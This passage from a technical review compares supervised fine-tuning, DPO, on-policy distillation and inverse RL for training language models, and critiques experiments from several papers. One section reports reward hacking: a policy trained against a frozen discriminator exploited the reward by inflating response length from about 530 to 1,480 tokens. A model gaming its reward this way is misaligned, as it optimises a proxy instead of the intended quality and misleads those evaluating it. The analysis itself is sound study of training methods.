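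When people wrote the demonstrations, no teacher probabilities are available. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, address this in robotics by learning a substitute teacher from the demonstrations. Like GAIL's discriminator, the substitute scores actions, but it also suggests them. The method beat strong baselines on six robot tasks and was more robust when demonstrations were few or noisy. The substitute can't contain more information about the demonstrator than the demonstrations do, so it would not supply the missing response in the example with 72 questions. The method's benefit must come from practice in the environment and from how the networks generalise.

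### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A developer could settle much of this by training students of several sizes on the same prompts, with the same computing budget and a verifier used only for the final test. One student would be the base model that RL turned into the teacher, and the others would be progressively smaller models that share its vocabulary. Each would go through four kinds of training.

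| Training | Trains on the student's own text? | Uses the teacher's probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | no | no |
| Inverse RL on the same demonstrations | yes | no |
| Distillation on the teacher's text | no | yes |
| On-policy distillation | yes | yes |

If drift is the main problem, inverse RL and on-policy distillation should beat SFT and off-policy distillation at every student size, and by more on longer responses. If the main problem is information missing from the demonstrations, both kinds of distillation should increasingly outperform SFT as the student shrinks, while inverse RL performs about as well as SFT. The best evidence for inverse RL would be if it beat SFT for small students without access to the teacher's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues compared SFT with on-policy distillation only for experts that the student could represent. For other experts, they ran only one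 of the two methods, and they did not test inverse RL.

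## Whether a reward is easier to learn than a policy

The oldest argument for inverse RL is that a goal is often simpler than the behaviour that reaches it, so a learner may need fewer examples to work out the goal. This argument does not depend on drift or on small students. Swamy and colleagues use it to explain why training against a reward model beats offline DPO on the same preference pairs, a result that contradicts their own equivalence theorems. They expect the explanation to cover demonstrations too, but their experiments do not test that.

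### The exit and the route

In a maze with 100 cells, where a walker can move in four directions, a policy has to give a direction for every cell, so there are $4^{100}$ possible policies. If the learner has a map and knows that the walker is heading for one particular cell, there are only 100 possible goals. The bounds on how many examples behaviour cloning needs grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is about 139 for the policies and 4.6 for the goals. By this measure, learning the goal takes about a thirtieth as many examples. A learner that knows the goal can also plan a route from any cell, including cells that appear in no example.

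Swamy and colleagues apply the same maze example to preference pairs. Learning a reward model requires only some pairs in which a run that reaches the exit without crossing a wall is preferred to one that does not, while learning a policy requires examples that show which direction to take from every cell.

The other classical argument, as Arora and Doshi describe it, is that a reward can remain useful after the environment changes in ways that make a policy useless. This matters less for text. In control problems, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the learner choose the environments in which the expert demonstrates, so it can learn a transferable reward from few demonstrations.

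A reward is not always simpler than a policy. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* advises designers to ask which of them describes the task more simply. A reward for placing a four-legged robot's feet carries over to new terrain, but a reward for handling objects is often hard to recover, because it is unclear which features of the scene matter.

A related idea in computer science is the generation-verification gap, which means that for some problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. For example, a Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. With 20 points, checking a proposed route takes 20 look-ups, but there can be about $6\times10^{16}$ routes to search. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, then no fast algorithm can solve some problems whose answers are quick to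 check. This gap in computing time becomes a gap in the number of examples needed only if simpler functions take fewer examples to learn.

### A reward model as large as the policy

In the maze, the goal is easier to learn because there are far fewer possible goals than policies. Language-model developers usually lose that advantage because they build the reward model from the same network as the policy, and often start both from the same checkpoint. Such a reward model can represent about as many functions as the policy can, so there are no longer far fewer candidates for the reward. Ng and Russell's original argument implicitly depended on a much smaller set of rewards.

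Swamy and colleagues reply that counting candidates is a poor way to predict how neural networks behave. Large networks trained by gradient descent seem to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they could represent both, though researchers disagree about why. If the true reward is simple, a large reward model might therefore learn it from few examples, while a policy of the same size still has to learn something complicated. No theorem about equally expressive classes can settle whether this happens, so Swamy and colleagues ran experiments.

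### On-policy and offline DPO from the same pairs

Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens, using preference data from Stiennon and colleagues' project. They first fine-tuned openly available Pythia models on about 117,000 posts with human-written summaries. They then used each resulting SFT model as the starting point for both a policy and a reward model, and trained both on the same 92,900 preference pairs. The reward model differed from the policy only in its last layer, which gave one score for a whole summary.

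Offline DPO trained directly on the human pairs. For on-policy DPO, the current policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. Both methods used the same loss and settings, so only the pairs differed. The policy generated all its summaries before the round of training began, so they became slightly out of date as training went on.

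GPT-4o then compared each model's summaries with the human-written ones on 600 posts, with no ties allowed. The table gives win rates averaged over three training runs.

| Pairs and model size | Offline DPO | On-policy DPO from the SFT model | On-policy DPO from the offline DPO model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs, 1.4 billion parameters | 49.7% | 56.1% | 59.3% |
| Human pairs, 2.8 billion parameters | 54.9% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
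| Pairs written by the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o, 1.4 billion parameters | 56.8% | 58.8% | 65.2% |

The SFT models alone won 26.2% and 30.5% of comparisons. With 600 posts, sampling error is about 2 points, so the gaps of 5 to 10 points on human pairs are probably real. The difference between the two on-policy results at the larger size may be due to chance.

On-policy DPO's advantage over offline DPO does not come from more training. Offline DPO and on-policy DPO from the SFT model took the same number of steps. A second pass of offline DPO raised the smaller model from 49.7% to 52.2%, whereas an on-policy round of the same length raised it to 59.3%. An earlier version of the paper also measured the training objective, which combines the likelihood of the preference data with a penalty for diverging from the reference model. On-policy training improved this too, so its gains did not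 come only from exploiting GPT-4o's preferences.

### Five explanations and their tests

Swamy and colleagues considered six explanations for the gap and argued against the first four.

One possibility is that a model's own responses are valuable in themselves. The paper answers this only with a theoretical argument, that a reward model's labels cannot add human judgements. This leaves open whether the same information is more useful when it is attached to responses the model actually writes.

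Another explanation is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference model. The reverse-KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, so a fixed dataset can enforce it only if it covers everything the policy might write. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but note that adding an explicit reverse-KL penalty to DPO narrows the gap in other researchers' experiments without closing it. They also note that on-policy training does better even on tasks where staying near the reference hardly matters, and that their own offline and on-policy runs used the same regulariser. The last point is weak, because the same formula has a different effect on human pairs than on pairs the policy wrote, and the explanation is about that difference.

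On-policy training might also be an easier optimisation problem, because extra examples can make a solution easier to find even when they contain no new information. To test this, Swamy and colleagues added the posts from the SFT dataset to the on-policy round, which nearly tripled the number of posts. The win rate rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one, both well within sampling error. This is good evidence that the added posts help little, but the original posts may already have provided most of the benefit.

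The fourth explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data, since the human pairs compare summaries from many systems. Swamy and colleagues tested this with a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o picked the winner. An on-policy round after offline DPO still gained 8.4 points, which counts against the explanation. But when on-policy DPO started from the SFT model, its gain fell from 6.4 points to 2.0. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because that procedure mostly relabels summaries from the same model. Offline DPO was also now training on pairs written by its own starting model, so the source of the responses seems to matter, whatever the complexity of the reward.

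Finally, reward models might generalise better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues compared three kinds of reward model at each size: the usual kind, which outputs a single score, one that used the policy's log-probability as the score, and one that used DPO's log ratio of the policy to the reference model. Their likelihoods on held-out human preference pairs, where guessing gives 0.5, were as follows.

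| Model size | DPO's log ratio | Log-probability | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 0.526 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 0.545 | 0.598 | 0.610 |

The ranking was the same when each reward model had to pick the best of up to 25 new summaries. This supports the explanation, but Swamy and colleagues object that it doesn't explain why models with the same data and starting point already differ on familiar kinds of response.

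The training settings may be part of the cause. The single-score models used a learning rate ten times as high as the others and half the batch size, so they received twice as many updates per pass through the data. Swamy and colleagues found that a low learning rate worked best for DPO, so the lower rate is defensible for training policies, but the difference makes the comparison between reward models less controlled. The likelihoods also depend on how strongly each method scales its scores.

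### A search among policies with simple rewards

Swamy and colleagues favour the remaining explanation, which is that the reward model learns a relatively simple reward and the RL step then returns a policy that is optimal for it. The two stages therefore search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline DPO searches among all policies. In the maze, this would mean choosing among 100 routes to possible exits instead of $4^{100}$ sets of directions.

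One might object that DPO's change of variables turns every policy into a reward and back, so learning one should be as hard as learning the other. Swamy and colleagues answer that the conversion is much harder in one direction. A policy's logits work as values, and for a reward $r$ with a bonus for variety, the value of adding token $a$ to the text so far, $s$, is

$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\text{ beginning with }(s,a)}e^{\,r(x,y)}$$

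The sum covers every complete response that could follow. A reward model can score a finished summary by whether it mentions the main point. A policy has to generate an opening that leaves room for the main point, so the logits for its first token depend on everything that could come later. DPO fits these logits directly, so it has to learn the result of this planning as well as the goal.

The evidence that the reward is simple comes from experiments in which Swamy and colleagues varied the sizes of the policy and the reward model. With a policy of 6.9 billion parameters, a reward model of 1.4 billion chose the best of up to 25 summaries about as well as one of 6.9 billion. With a policy of 1.4 billion, a larger reward model brought no visible improvement, but a larger policy did. These results are consistent with a simple reward, but noisy labels could also limit all the reward models to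 the same performance. The experiments also sampled the summaries at a temperature of 0.1, so the candidates were probably similar, and even a much better reward model could have gained little by choosing among them.

If the explanation is right, on-policy training should have no advantage when checking a response is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

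The first experiment used two-word summaries. Summaries this short need little planning, and for a single token the reward determines the policy by a simple formula. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs and the reference summaries, and judged the results on 6,000 posts. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further on-policy round raised this to 23.2%. That gain of 1.3 points compares with 9.6 points for the same step on ordinary summaries.

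The next experiment used a more complicated reward, ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary that the model could not see. To compute it exactly, a reward model would have to store the reference for every post, and a policy that stored the same references could copy them out. Offline DPO scored 0.354, an on-policy round after it scored 0.352, and a second pass of offline DPO scored 0.358.

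Both results match the prediction and support the hypothesis, since either could have contradicted it. But other explanations predict them too. A fixed dataset covers two-word summaries far better than long ones, so offline DPO should also stay near the reference model more easily. In the ROUGE-L test, the offline pairs were already the best and worst of 25 summaries from the SFT model, so offline DPO had much of the benefit of on-policy data. A reward model that cannot predict the hidden reference also gives poor guidance, whatever the reason for its usual success.

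A sharper test would vary the amount of data. With unlimited pairs, the policy would have examples for every situation, so the advantage should disappear. The earlier version reported a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues say the dataset may be too small for the gap to start closing. That is possible, but this part of the hypothesis has no direct support until someone observes the gap closing.

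### Ranking well without writing well

The strongest challenge comes from Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. They agree that a reward model that outputs a single score usually ranks responses better than DPO's log ratio, but dispute that this is because the model behind the log ratio has to learn to generate.

They prove that a policy's log ratio can separate every correct response from every incorrect one even if the policy almost never writes a correct response. The policy can score correct responses higher by a margin $\delta$ without raising their total probability by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If the reference model finds a Hamiltonian cycle once in a trillion attempts and $\delta/\beta=3$, a policy that finds one only about 20 times in a trillion could still provide a perfect checker. For example, the policy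 could leave most of its choices unchanged and lower the probability of the end token after a route that fails, which requires checking the route but not planning it.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Pythia-1B. Each prompt described a network, and the chosen response was a Hamiltonian cycle while the rejected one was not. On new networks, the log ratio identified the correct cycle 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate score. The same model generated no correct cycles. It therefore learned to check cycles without learning to generate them, even on a task with a generation-verification gap.

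Their own explanation is that the log ratio is more sensitive to exact wording than a single-score model is. A single-score model computes its reward from an internal representation of the whole response. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so raising the score of one tends to raise the score of its paraphrases. The log ratio instead depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Making "yes" more likely at some position takes probability away from "certainly", so training on one agreeable answer can lower the reward of another.

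In a small test, both kinds of model were trained to prefer four responses that expressed agreement to four that expressed disagreement. Both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the single-score models were still right every time, but the log-ratio models were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. The pattern was similar but weaker in tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. After training on general chat, single-score models did better on paraphrased and translated responses, but log-ratio models did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

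That last result counts against the simplicity argument. If separate reward models had learned the simpler and more general idea of quality, they should keep their advantage in new subjects. But ranking accuracy is not all that matters for training a policy. Razin and colleagues also found that single-score models consistently put a wider margin between the better and the worse response, which earlier work had shown to help RL. Their resistance to changes in wording could help too, because the policy's new responses are often rewordings of old ones. A separate reward model would then be worth having for reasons largely unrelated to whether rewards are simpler than policies.

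### From preference pairs to demonstrations

Swamy and colleagues say that their argument applies equally to SFT, and they cite inverse RL experiments on language models as further evidence. The mathematics carries over from one stage to the other. But the argument also requires that a simple reward can be recovered from the data, and demonstrations contain less information than preference pairs about what to avoid.

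Joshi and colleagues give a minimal example. Every question can be answered 0 or 1, and the marking scheme is either strict, accepting only 0, or lenient, accepting both. If the strict scheme is correct, every demonstration is a 0, which fits both schemes. A learner that adopts the lenient scheme and answers 1 on new questions will always be wrong, however many demonstrations it has seen. One preference pair with 0 chosen over 1 would favour the strict scheme. In the maze, demonstrations show the walker reaching the exit, but they don't show that walking through a wall is forbidden.

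Even so, their general theory provides the best support for learning rewards from demonstrations. They consider a demonstrator who always gives a best answer, and compare assuming a short list of possible rewards with assuming a short list of possible demonstrators. Any list of demonstrators can be turned into a list of rewards of at most the same length, by replacing each demonstrator with a reward for whatever that demonstrator might write. But a short list of rewards can allow a far longer list of demonstrators. Suppose 100 questions have ten correct answers each. A single reward describes all the correct answers, but a demonstrator could choose evenly among any nonempty subset of them for each question. These choices alone allow $(2^{10}-1)^{100}$ demonstrators, a number whose natural logarithm is about 693.

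A simple reward helps only if the learning algorithm can exploit its simplicity. An algorithm that follows the majority of the reward schemes still consistent with the data can make almost as many mistakes as there are schemes. Joshi and colleagues' weighting rule, which favours schemes that reject the learner's own answer, reduces the possible mistakes to the logarithm of the number of schemes. The discriminator in adversarial imitation is trained on a similar contrast, between demonstrations and the learner's answers, which is encouraging for that method. But the rule keeps a separate weight for every scheme, which is impossible when each setting of a neural network's billions of parameters is a different scheme, and the proof does not extend to a discriminator trained by gradient descent.

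Another theoretical result appears to favour rewards more directly, but it relies on rewards recorded with the experts' solutions, which plain demonstrations lack. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), which pairs a policy that proposes actions with a verifier that picks one, restates this earlier theorem about experts who solve problems in different ways. With $n$ examples of length $H$, cloning leaves a gap in reward of at least order $\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ measures how much the experts vary, while the error of a verifier trained on the recorded rewards shrinks like $H/n$. If $\sigma=1$ and $H=100$, ignoring constants, the two are equal at 10,000 examples, and at a million the verifier's error is a tenth of the cloning gap.

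The reward that inverse RL infers may also not be simple. A person comparing two summaries can ignore differences in phrasing, so the reward behind the choice may depend on little more than accuracy and coverage. The discriminator in inverse RL also rewards the demonstrator's habits of phrasing, so a perfect one is as complicated as the demonstrator's writing. Swamy and colleagues' closest experiment to this is the ROUGE-L test, which rewarded resemblance to a human-written text, and the reward model brought no benefit there.

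Restricting the reward might avoid this problem. In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) train a model so that its own responses match reference responses in the statistics of certain features. If the statistics are averages, this is equivalent to inverse RL whose reward must be a weighted sum of the features, so the method cannot reward every quirk of the reference text. The method matched the accuracy of RL with a verifier while using only reference responses. On-policy training can therefore work well without preference pairs, but the result does not show how much of the benefit comes from the simple reward and how much from training on the model's own text.

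## Experiments that train on the same demonstrations with and without a learned reward

Five studies have trained language models on the same demonstrations with and without a learned reward. In each, at least one model with a learned reward beat SFT. But these models usually had other advantages too, such as more computation, more prompts or feedback from another model on every response, which could explain much of the gains.

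### Small gains in quality, larger ones in variety

The broadest early comparison, by Wulfmeier and colleagues in 2024, used models that are small by current standards. They trained three T5 models, with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, to write one-sentence news summaries (XSUM) and solve school word problems (GSM8K). They also trained a PaLM 2 model on GSM8K, summaries of Reddit posts (TLDR) and 285 million examples of English-to-German translation (WMT22). They measured word overlap with a reference text for summaries and translations, and counted correct answers for GSM8K, rather than using a judge.

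On T5, inverse soft-Q learning and GAIL both scored slightly higher than SFT, most clearly on GSM8K. Inverse soft-Q learning had a larger advantage in variety, measured by how little a model's outputs overlapped with one another. Adding an entropy bonus to SFT can also make the text more varied, but when Wulfmeier and colleagues tried this, quality dropped sharply. On PaLM 2, they varied the sampling temperature instead, and inverse soft-Q learning did best at low temperatures, though SFT was still competitive where accuracy was low.

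The clearest results are from translation, where SFT scored 32.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. The offline version of inverse soft-Q learning beat SFT with all seven settings, and scored 34.6 with the one that did best on separate development data. Two further SFT runs scored 32.3 and 32.8, so the gain of about 2 points is much larger than the variation between SFT runs.

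Adding some of the model's own text (on-policy data) to the training mix left the best translation score at 34.5. On GSM8K, with the smallest T5 model, it barely changed accuracy but increased variety. Wulfmeier and colleagues used a toy problem to explain why on-policy data helped so little. An agent follows a path, and 10% of its moves go wrong. The on-policy version beat the offline one by more than 11% in success rate when the agent could return to the path after a wrong move, but the difference was within the noise when it could not return, as in text.

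Inverse soft-Q learning helped partly by resisting overfitting. On the smallest subsets of XSUM, SFT's score fell as training went on, while inverse soft-Q learning's did not. Stopping SFT at the right moment would avoid some of that decline. The offline method's updates took at most 44% longer than SFT's.

Wulfmeier and colleagues also checked whether responses with a high learned reward were good. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank responses identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. For a version trained partly on its own text, the reward's correlation was 0.64 with word overlap on TLDR, 0.43 with BLEU on WMT22 and 0.17 with accuracy on GSM8K. The same calculation for SFT gave values between −0.05 and 0.04.

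SFT is a weak baseline here because it doesn't constrain the values that enter the calculation. The correlations also compare responses to different prompts, so they may partly reflect which prompts were easy. Best-of-N and RL require a reward that can rank responses to the same prompt.

### Alternating a reward and a policy

Li and colleagues tested two algorithms, one with a separate reward model and one close to SPIN. For the first, they fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on about 160,000 chosen responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then used a public reward model to select the 10,000 highest-scoring responses as demonstrations for either more SFT or inverse RL. The same reward model gave responses from inverse RL a higher average score than those from SFT.

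Using one reward model to pick the demonstrations and to judge the results is fair to SFT, because SFT and inverse RL trained on the same 10,000 responses. It also makes the result easier to interpret, because we know what the demonstrations were selected for, and inverse RL got closer to it than SFT did. But the result is weak evidence about what people would prefer, because any mistakes in the reward model affect both the selection and the judging.

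For the algorithm close to SPIN, Li and colleagues used 50,000 dialogues from UltraChat and averaged scores on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which test knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | Zephyr, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.27 | 59.48 |
| SFT on the 50,000 dialogues | 37.27 | not run |
| SPIN, first round | 37.35 | 60.32 |
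| SPIN, second round | 37.18 | 61.02 |
| Li and colleagues' algorithm, best setting | 37.69 | 61.03 |

The Pythia gain is tiny, and the best setting used twice as many passes over the data as SFT. With the same number of passes as SFT, the new algorithm scored 37.36 or 37.43. It raised the larger model's score by about 1.5 points, but SPIN raised it by nearly the same amount. Li and colleagues did not run further SFT on the larger model because it had already been through SFT and they expected more to make it worse. These benchmarks also provide little evidence of whether a model gives helpful answers in conversation.

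Zeng, Liu and colleagues measured that more directly. Their demonstrator, a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model trained by RLHF, wrote 10,000 summaries of Reddit posts. After SFT on these summaries, a 1-billion-parameter student beat the demonstrator in 24% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. Several rounds of reward learning and PPO raised this to 33%. Zeng, Liu and colleagues do not report how they counted ties. If there were no ties, the Bradley-Terry model implies that inverse RL closed about two-fifths of the quality gap that remained between student and demonstrator after SFT.

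The student still scored well below 50%, the level a perfect imitator would reach. The demonstrator had learned from human comparisons, so its summaries indirectly reflected those comparisons, but SFT learned from the same summaries. A more serious concern is that inverse RL could use every prompt in the Reddit dataset, while SFT could use only the 10,000 with a demonstration.

In a second experiment, Zeng, Liu and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained with SFT on UltraChat. In each round, the policy generated 32 responses to each prompt and trained on those the learned reward scored highest and lowest. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers out of 10, the policy's score rose from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two, while SPIN reached 6.16 and then fell to 3.29. The policy's leaderboard average rose from 60.0 to 62.8.

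The only SFT baseline was the starting model, so the extra training may have contributed. The learned reward was also uneven. Its average accuracy on RewardBench was 69.8%, against 55.9% for the SFT model, but on the safety category accuracy fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, about chance. A reward model may learn little about when to refuse from dialogues meant to be helpful.

### Self-Rewarding PPO and longer answers

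Zhang, Qiu and colleagues tested Self-Rewarding PPO on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, after SFT on the 326,000 demonstrations in Tulu-v2-mix. They averaged results over four benchmarks: IFEval, where a program checks whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit; GSM8K; GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; and AlpacaEval, where a language model compares responses with those of a reference model.

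The Mistral model's average rose from 30.0 after SFT to 32.4 after PPO. SPIN scored 28.3. When Zhang, Qiu and colleagues ran SFT for six passes over the data instead of two, the average fell to 24.2, so more SFT would not have produced the same gain, at least for this model.

About 60% of the improvement in the average came from AlpacaEval, which reports both a raw win rate and one adjusted for response length. The two win rates changed very differently. Each cell in the table gives the win rate after SFT and then after PPO.

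| Model and demonstrations | Adjusted for length | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Tulu only | 9.0% → 12.5% | 4.6% → 13.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, Tulu only | 9.5% → 11.9% | 5.0% → 8.0% |
| Mistral-7B, Tulu and 9,000 GPT-4 responses | 22.6% → 21.7% | 16.2% → 21.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, Tulu and 9,000 GPT-4 responses | 19.7% → 19.2% | 14.3% → 23.5% |

With the better demonstrations from GPT-4, PPO raised the raw win rate a lot but slightly lowered the adjusted one. This is most likely because PPO made the responses longer, which the reward encourages.

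The IFEval results are more convincing because a program checks the responses. Llama-3-8B rose from 28.4% after SFT to 41.5% after PPO under the more lenient of two scoring rules, compared with 34.8% after six passes of SFT and 31.1% after PPO with a public reward model trained on preferences. Its GPQA score with step-by-step reasoning fell from 25.7% to 18.3%. PPO also used prompts from UltraFeedback that the SFT baseline in these runs was not trained on. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues found that the method works better when SFT and PPO share some prompts.

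### A reward with eight inputs

A reward model that reads the whole response can learn any quirk of the demonstrator's style. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, avoid this by reducing each response to eight numbers before the discriminator sees it:

- a helpfulness score from 1 to 10, given by the language model Gemma-3-27B
- a harmlessness score from the same model
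- the shares of the response that belong to each of five topics, which a statistical model finds from word counts
- the length in tokens

Their method is called PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations). Its discriminator is a logistic regression,

$$D(x,y)=\sigma\big(w^\top P_2(\phi(x,y))+b\big)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the eight features, after rescaling, and $P_2$ adds their squares and the products of every pair, which makes 44 numbers in all. Fitting the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ takes little computation, and anyone can read the weights. The policy's reward is $\log D$. The discriminator can do no better than guess exactly when the demonstrations and the policy's responses have the same average for each of the 44 numbers. PARED therefore can't teach the policy anything about the demonstrator that these numbers fail to capture.

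The main experiment used 4,000 demonstrations. GPT-5.1 produced them by answering 2,000 prompts from HH-RLHF twice, once for adults and once, more cautiously, for children of about 9 to 13. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had already been through its developer's alignment training. A label in the system prompt, "Population: A" or "Population: B", marked the audience, and each audience had its own discriminator. PARED alternated between refitting the discriminators on the policy's recent responses and updating the policy with GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt.

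Wiliński and colleagues compared PARED with SFT and two other methods, DPO and direct-score RL. DPO used the demonstrations as chosen responses and the original Qwen model's saved responses as rejected ones. Direct-score RL used the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward, with no discriminator.

Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model with the original on 400 new prompts for each audience. It judged every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts differed. The win rates below exclude ties and have 95% intervals of roughly ±3 to 5 points. The second model is Gemma 3-4B, and the last column uses 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts with demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2 for a single general audience.

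| Training | Qwen, 4,000 demonstrations | Qwen, 500 demonstrations | Gemma, 4,000 demonstrations | Qwen, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% | 50.1% | 56.1% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% | 51.7% | 71.7% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% | 61.8% | 66.6% |
| DPO | 46.9% | – | 47.1% | – |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | – | 54.2% | – |
| Direct-score RL | 72.4% | – | 68.4% | – |
| SFT, then direct-score RL | 73.8% | – | 75.9% | – |

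With 4,000 demonstrations on Qwen, PARED alone did worse than SFT, but PARED after SFT did better than either. Its lead over SFT is too large to be sampling error in the evaluation. Its lead over DPO after SFT is less certain, because the two intervals overlap and the two models were not compared directly. Counting each tie as half a win lowers all the win rates but doesn't change their order, with 81.3% for SFT followed by PARED, 77.1% for SFT followed by DPO and 73.9% for SFT.

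With 500 demonstrations, PARED beat SFT whether it started from the original model or from the SFT model. The result from the original model is more reliable, because in separate runs without the length feature, PARED alone scored 70.7%, while PARED after SFT scored 58.0%, the same as SFT. Wiliński and colleagues had even picked the saved versions of both PARED models using the test judgements, which should have inflated those models' scores.

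The ranking changes again in the other two columns. On UltraFeedback, PARED alone has the highest win rate, though its interval overlaps with that of PARED after SFT. On Gemma, neither SFT nor PARED alone improved on the original model. PARED after SFT did, mostly on the children's prompts, and it beat the SFT model in 65.9% of direct comparisons, excluding ties. But direct-score RL after SFT did much better than PARED after SFT.

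In a more modest test of PARED's reward, using best-of-N, Wiliński and colleagues trained discriminators to separate GPT-5.1's demonstrations from responses by another model, GPT-OSS-20B, and used them to choose among 16 responses from that model. The chosen response beat a random one in 58.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. The discriminators were much better at their original task, scoring a demonstration above a GPT-OSS-20B response 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. When both responses came from GPT-5.1, one with the special instructions and one without, this fell to 68% across the two audiences. So even with only eight features, the discriminators partly learn to recognize which model wrote a response.

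### How a frozen reward led to longer and longer responses

The policy can exploit a reward that stays fixed while it trains. When Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminators once, after SFT, and left them unchanged, the policy's average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. Its win rate against the original Qwen model ended at 58.1%, below the 79.0% achieved by SFT alone.

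The discriminator's weights explain what happened. For adults, it gave length a weight of 2.57 and squared length a weight of 2.75, with length measured in units of 2,048 tokens. Together, these terms add about 2.4 to the score when a response grows from 532 to 1,480 tokens, which multiplies the estimated odds that the demonstrator wrote it by about 11. The discriminator had learned from responses of ordinary length that somewhat longer ones were more likely to be demonstrations, but nothing in its training data showed that a response could be far too long. By the end, it scored a demonstration above a policy response only about 8% of the time.

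Refitting the discriminators during training prevented this. The average length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens, and the policy beat its frozen-reward counterpart in 84.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. Once the policy writes more than the demonstrator, refitted discriminators associate length with the policy, so the reward no longer favours writing more.

Frozen rewards don't always fail so badly. When training started from the original Qwen model, the frozen version did not produce runaway length, and it reached 67.0%, against 72.1% with refitting. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the eight features, frozen and refitted discriminators performed about equally well. Removing it also raised PARED without an SFT stage to 84.6%, above the 79.0% for SFT, although the two figures come from separate batches of judgements. Whether PARED beats SFT without an SFT stage therefore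 depends on whether length is included.

This also matters for Self-Rewarding PPO and for the experiments in which Li and colleagues trained a separate reward model for only one round, because both kept the reward fixed. Those experiments stayed closer to their starting models or trained for less time, but nothing in them would have corrected a shortcut.

### What the quality scores contribute

PARED needs no new preference labels, but two of its eight features are scores that Gemma-3-27B gives the response. Swamy and colleagues argue that a reward learned from demonstrations can't contain more information than the demonstrations. That argument doesn't apply to PARED, because the scores add information from outside the demonstrations.

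With the scores alone as its reward, direct-score RL reached 72.4% from the original Qwen model without using any demonstrated response, practically the same as PARED's 72.1%. On Gemma it reached 68.4%, against 61.8% for PARED after SFT, but this lead disappears if each tie counts as half a win, because 455 of the 800 comparisons were ties. The case for using the demonstrations in the reward rests on Qwen after SFT, where PARED scored 85.8% and direct-score RL 73.8%. Wiliński and colleagues conclude that it helps to learn how the demonstrator balances the features instead of just maximising the scores.

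That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison favours PARED in one respect. The judge applies different standards for adults and children, and PARED has a separate reward for each, whereas direct-score RL uses the same reward for both. A fairer baseline would weight the two scores differently for each audience.

It is also unclear whether PARED improved the SFT model by making it a better imitator. After SFT, the discriminators scored the demonstration above the policy's output only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. During PARED training, the distance between the policy's features and the demonstrator's grew from 0.0075 to 0.0236 on a standard measure of distance between distributions. It also grew in the Gemma and UltraFeedback runs that started from SFT. So the win rate rose while the policy moved away from the demonstrations in the features that define the reward. When PARED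 started from the original Qwen model, by contrast, the distance fell by about 70% or more on both datasets.

The learned weights may have pushed the policy towards higher quality scores, which the judge also rewarded. The judge may also have scored the responses higher because they were somewhat longer. It doesn't reward length without limit, since the 1,480-token responses did badly, but it could still score 650 tokens above 550. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that style and length may explain part of the gain.

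The PARED paper fits a discriminator on only the length and topic features to study its weights, but does not train a policy with it. If PARED still improved on SFT without Gemma's scores, more of the improvement would be attributable to the demonstrations.

### Which gains survive, and a cleaner test

The methods also differ in how much computation they use. In the main experiment, PARED made five passes over the prompts with four responses each, so the policy generated 80,000 responses and Gemma-3-27B scored each one twice. SFT made one pass over 4,000 demonstrations, and DPO made one pass over 4,000 pairs. The methods compared in the other studies differ in similar ways.

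| Experiment | What the learned reward used besides the demonstrations | SFT baseline with comparable training |
|---|---|---|
| Wulfmeier and colleagues, offline | nothing | yes, apart from slower updates |
| Li and colleagues, close to SPIN | nothing | on the smaller model only |
| Zeng, Liu and colleagues, summaries | extra prompts | no |
| Zhang, Qiu and colleagues | extra prompts | partly: six passes of SFT |
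| Wiliński and colleagues | quality scores from Gemma-3-27B | no |

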